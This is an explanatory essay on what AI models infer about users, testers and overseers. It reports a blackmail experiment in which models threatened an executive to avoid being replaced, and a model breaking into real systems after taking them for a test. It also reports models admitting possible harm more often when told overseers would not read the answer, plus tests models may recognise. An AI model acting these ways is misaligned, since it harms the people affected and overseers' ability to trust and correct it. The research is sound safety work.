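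A companion's knowledge of a person may matter more as their relationship grows, but the evidence so far is limited. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a questionnaire and a third had neither. How close people felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. However, five days is a short time for a relationship to develop, and the study examined advice rather than attempts to get people to act against their interests.

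Repetition could also make up for forgetting. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a conversation with an AI persuader, the conversation's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assistant that someone uses every day could renew the effect, although Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that influence built up over eight weeks.

Trials of tailoring also leave out the choice of whom to contact. They give every participant a message and measure whether a tailored one works better. A fraudster can benefit from personal data without tailoring the message, by choosing who receives it. A fake text about a delivery fee is most convincing to someone who is waiting for a parcel, and a model with access to inboxes could use the facts and dates in them to find those people and send the text on the right day, without inferring anything about their personalities.

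Private leverage depends even more directly on knowledge. The man with the heart attack may pay to keep it from his employer, even if arguments don't persuade him. A blackmailer only needs a model to find a damaging secret about some people, with enough proof to make the threat credible, so the model can be wrong about most people. The political trials are almost irrelevant to this risk because leverage changes what someone does without changing what they believe.

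The claim that knowing a person makes persuasion stronger is weak for political opinion, where tailoring messages to the individual adds little on average. It is much more plausible for fraud and blackmail, though that case rests mostly on reasoning, because researchers can't ethically blackmail people to test it.

### Testing for harmful manipulation

Rules and tests for AI models define manipulation in different ways. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that the EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Developers have to judge a model before release, when those outcomes have not happened yet, and they cannot ethically cause volunteers significant harm to test for them. The researchers therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes what people believe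 and do.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and others read information cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end. The model's published documentation includes some of the results.

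In the policy conversations, software looked for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the manipulative one had no significant advantage over the other. The manipulative version was better at strengthening the views people already held about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements.

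These results make it difficult to set a safety threshold. A limit on how often a model uses manipulative tactics could flag a model whose tactics don't work and miss one that persuades people with many false claims. A limit on persuasion alone would also flag a model that changes minds with good evidence. The results also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a model that passes in one country might fail in another.

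The test also did not vary what Gemini knew about the participants, so it cannot show whether observation makes manipulation more effective. Researchers could test this by recruiting volunteers who agree to share their messages, then giving the model each volunteer's own messages, a stranger's or none. If the model changed more decisions with the volunteer's own messages than with a stranger's, that would be good evidence that it had learned something useful for influencing that person.

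## What models know about their users, testers and overseers

An AI model can draw conclusions about the people who test and supervise it from their inboxes, calendars and chats with it, just as it can from anyone else's data. Such conclusions are part of what researchers call situational awareness.

*Taken out of context* (2023) calls a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a matter of degree. It also warns against confusing the term with awareness in philosophy or psychology, because researchers can test for situational awareness by observing a model's behaviour.

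A model can know what it is, whether someone is testing it and who it is dealing with, but it can also know one of these without the others. For example, a chatbot could guess that a user is a nurse without recognising that the conversation is a test. Models' knowledge of themselves seems to have improved early on. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that models were unaware of some basic facts about themselves, but a model that Langosco and colleagues tested a year later answered 85% of the same questions correctly. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes SAD, a later test of situational awareness with over 13,000 questions. Finding out what a model has inferred about a person requires different experiments.

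### Pictures of users that nobody asked for

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models invent thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social status. They then trained probes to tell these groups of users apart from the activations. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

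In one version, the researchers ended each conversation with "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. The best probes were right for 94–98% of the conversations they had not trained on. The added words could have prompted the chatbot to guess, but a second set of probes, which used only the activations at the end of the user's last message, was still right for 91–96%. The activations therefore contained the information before the words were added. Accuracy was generally higher in later layers, which suggests that the probes were not just picking up the words of the conversation.

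Invented users are probably easier to classify than real ones, because the researchers had told the models to make each conversation reflect the user's gender. The researchers also tried the probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six messages, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult woman with a degree" every time would have scored about 86%, because all 19 people had a university degree, 11 were women and probably none was over 64.

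ChatGPT's memory contains plain-language notes about the user, nearly all of which ChatGPT writes without being asked. In the study mentioned earlier, which appeared at the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash and colleagues found notes for 65 of the 80 users. Of these notes, 52% included some psychological detail, such as what the user wanted, planned, felt or believed. One note recorded a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions.

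Much of this detail is less intimate than that example. Desires, which included ordinary preferences, were by far the most common kind, appearing in 73% of the psychological notes, while emotions appeared in 14%. Most of the notes repeat what the user said, so they are better evidence of what ChatGPT keeps than of its skill at psychology. The study's lead author, Abhisek Dash, suggests an innocent reason in Harrison Dupré (2026), *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users*. He says a system that talks to people may need to know more about them to hold an effective conversation.

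ChatGPT's notes included health information for 35% of the participants, although OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT should not save such information unless the user asks. GPT-4o classified the notes and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on psychological content but only 74% on the legal categories of personal data, so the figures for sensitive data such as health information are less certain.

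A larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found much the same pattern in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. ChatGPT had created over 95% of the saved notes without a detected request. Both studies detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed requests worded differently.

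Zaman and Hoque also found that the notes tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting traits. For example, if a user mentions sleeping badly before an exam, a note that they have insomnia could mislead the chatbot for years. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations. This could correct such a mistake if later conversations contradict it, but could otherwise make the mistake harder to trace.

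### Answers that change with the person

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model uses the information it stores about a user. While the model was writing an answer, they added numbers to its activations to push its picture of the user towards, say, "older adult" or "adolescent". They asked 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 then tried to match the two answers to each question with the two kinds of user. It succeeded for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

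Some of the changes were hard to justify. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got an eight-day one after making the same change. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

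A model's mistakes about a user also affect its answers. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man who had not mentioned his gender, and the probes showed that it had classified him as a woman. Without the probes, he could only have guessed the reason.

This experiment shows that the internal picture can change answers. The researchers chose how strongly to change the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show how much answers vary in ordinary use. It also used a model from 2023. More recent experiments change the text the model reads rather than its activations. For example, when Jiang and colleagues told models to promote a voucher, the models appealed to money worries more often with customers who had mentioned being short of money.

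A model's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them. In a 2026 investigation of a security incident, Anthropic interrupted copies of its model Claude Mythos 5 to ask whether their actions might be causing real harm. The copies acknowledged that they might be 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when told that the answer was a private note the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large, but it is a reason for caution about what models tell their overseers, since even the higher figure may understate how often the copies recognized this possibility.

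### Recognising a test

Inferring things about a user can help a model recognise a test. Messages that read as if an AI researcher wrote them are presumably more common in tests than elsewhere, and a model can combine several such clues, as it does when it infers someone's home town. A model that can identify a writer from a single text would have an even stronger clue if that writer is known for testing models.

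A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The test would then reveal little about how the model behaves with real users, and nobody would notice that the test had failed. *Taken out of context* calls this a silent failure.

Researchers disagree about whether models know when someone is testing them. In a 2025 study, models did better than chance at judging whether transcripts of conversations came from tests. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that sorting transcripts is not the same as recognising one's own situation. They compare it to software that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

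The objection to the word "know" is fair, but a safety test can fail even if the model has no self-knowledge, as long as something about the test makes it behave differently. Newer evidence also doesn't depend on asking the models. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario set in a fictional AI research project and checked whether the models mentioned that it might be a test.

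Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. No model from another company did so in more than two. These counts do not show what made the models suspicious, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. In this scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with its assigned work about as often when it had mentioned a possible test (7 of 12 runs) as when it had not (4 of 8). With so few runs, this comparison could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

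### The executive's affair

In 2025, Anthropic and outside researchers published the best-known experiment on what a model might do with knowledge about an overseer. *Good Models, Bad Choices* describes how the researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where the models could read and send email. Each model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness.

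The emails then showed that the firm was adopting a more global outlook and would immediately replace the model with a newer version, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, was hiding an affair. The researchers discouraged milder responses, for instance by telling the model that the firm's decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. They counted a response as blackmail if another model judged it to be blackmail and a text search found a threat sent to the right address.

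All 16 models threatened to reveal the affair at least some of the time. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In an earlier version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The programmer Simon Willison quotes that figure from the system card, the safety document published with the model.

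The models could do this without being good judges of character, because the affair was mentioned in the emails and the models only had to notice that Kyle would want to keep it quiet. Many real secrets can also be found in emails.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call the scenario contrived because its designers had ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also compare the models to actors, since someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be harmless off stage. In their view, the experiment shows that models can produce blackmail but reveals little about how often they would do so in real life.

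Anthropic's researchers had made a similar point themselves, saying that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer more options (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). They also found that models almost always behaved harmlessly when nothing threatened them or their goals. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said that the exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to make policymakers take the risk seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026).

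The best reply to the critics is that a stress test can be useful without being realistic. The models' developers had trained them to be harmless, and nobody in the scenario told them to blackmail anyone, so the training had failed in at least one situation. That is worth knowing even if the situation is rare. But the 96% figure comes from one scenario and is not an estimate of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss.

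A real case with some similarities has since occurred. According to Lynch and colleagues, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a personalised attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The incident shows that such behaviour can happen outside a laboratory, though not how common it is.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the blackmail scenario. This result is harder to interpret because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic left the full results for this group of tests out of the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison also quotes, because the model had often said that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in these tests to be representative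 of real situations.

Anthropic's training experiments give some evidence of a more general improvement. Training a model on scenarios very similar to the tests reduced bad behaviour in them only from 22% to 15%, but adding discussion of the model's values to the same examples reduced it to 3%. Training on good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, which does not resemble the tests, also reduced it to 3%. A model trained on this advice did better in a broader assessment too, so it had probably learned more than how to pass one test. Anthropic still says its methods cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

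### Mistaking the real world for a test

Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In incidents that Anthropic investigated, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them online.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment only about 1% of the time.

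The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the model's mistake. Only the copies had to answer a direct question, and the original model had a reason to expect a simulation because its instructions described one. But these differences do not explain the whole gap. Anthropic replayed the incident and asked the model at various points whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had decided to upload the package, the model acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. Much later, when it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none, even though the evidence had become stronger.

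Recognising the situation did not always change what the model did. When Anthropic added signs at one point in the replay that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original upload only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet.

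Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. A person who shares a name with someone in a model's instructions could be harmed in the same way.

These incidents weaken the case that a model recognizes every test and waits for a real opportunity to misbehave. They are still worrying, because a model that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise can harm them without malice.

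### Knowledge, a reason and an opportunity

To exploit an overseer, a model needs useful knowledge about them, a reason to use it and an opportunity. The knowledge is probably the easiest to get, because a model that can read a company's email can search it for signs of an affair, a debt or a job application to a competitor.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a model would have a reason to use what it knows against someone. In the blackmail experiment, the bad behaviour nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the threats to the model and its goal, and later training reduced it further. But the reason could come from a user rather than the model's own goals. For example, an employee with a grudge could ask an assistant to find something embarrassing about a manager, and the model might comply.

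An opportunity requires some way to act, such as sending email without approval. An assistant that can act is also more likely to have the necessary knowledge, because the same permissions often provide both. Suppose one assistant in ten can read compromising messages and one in ten can send email without approval. Only one in 100 would have both permissions if they were unrelated, but one in ten would if companies gave them to the same assistants.

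Blackmail is also risky for the model because the overseer learns of the threat and can report it and have the model switched off, unless the secret is bad enough to keep them quiet. Flattering a tester would be much harder to notice. Models can flatter ordinary users, but that does not show they can influence a safety decision that several people make from written results.

### Limiting what models see

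Companies cannot yet be sure that a model will never have a reason to harm its overseers, but they can limit its information about them and the actions it can take. An assistant that schedules meetings can use a list of an executive's free times without seeing whom she is meeting. A company could also block a model's access to staff's private messages and to discussions about replacing it. The paper on the blackmail experiment advises against giving current models both sensitive information and the ability to act with little supervision.

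Limiting the data an assistant can access makes it less useful, since it cannot summarise email it cannot read. Nor do such limits remove what a model learned in training, which may include years of a well-known safety researcher's publications. Testers could use software to rewrite their messages and disguise their style, but models can still identify some authors from the rewritten text.

Users can limit what they reveal by leaving themselves out of their questions. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions this way, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that over 94% of the rewritten questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. However, they measured usefulness by how close the rewritten question was in meaning to the original, not by whether the answers were as good. Users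 also have to mention their medication if they want advice that takes account of it.

### Inspecting what models infer

A company could also check what a model has inferred about people. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the chatbot's current picture of them and let them correct it. Most of the 19 participants enjoyed using it, although some were uncomfortable seeing a machine's assessment of them, especially when it was wrong. A list of saved notes is easier to read, but it does not show what a model infers during a conversation, and it may be incomplete, as Jarin and colleagues found with commercial assistants.

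A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. The dashboard covered four attributes, so it would not have shown that a model had classified somebody as a safety tester or as a person with a secret. Researchers could train probes for those categories too, but only if they thought to look for them.

Anthropic's investigation used a newer tool that describes activations in a paragraph of ordinary language, so researchers don't have to choose categories in advance. Its descriptions can include invented details, so Anthropic gave them more weight when a second tool pointed to the same idea, but still regarded them as weak evidence.

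Inspection also creates a privacy problem, because a record of what a model has inferred about its overseers is a file on the company's staff. If the inferences are accurate, the record could be as damaging as the emails they came from, and the company would have to decide who may read it.
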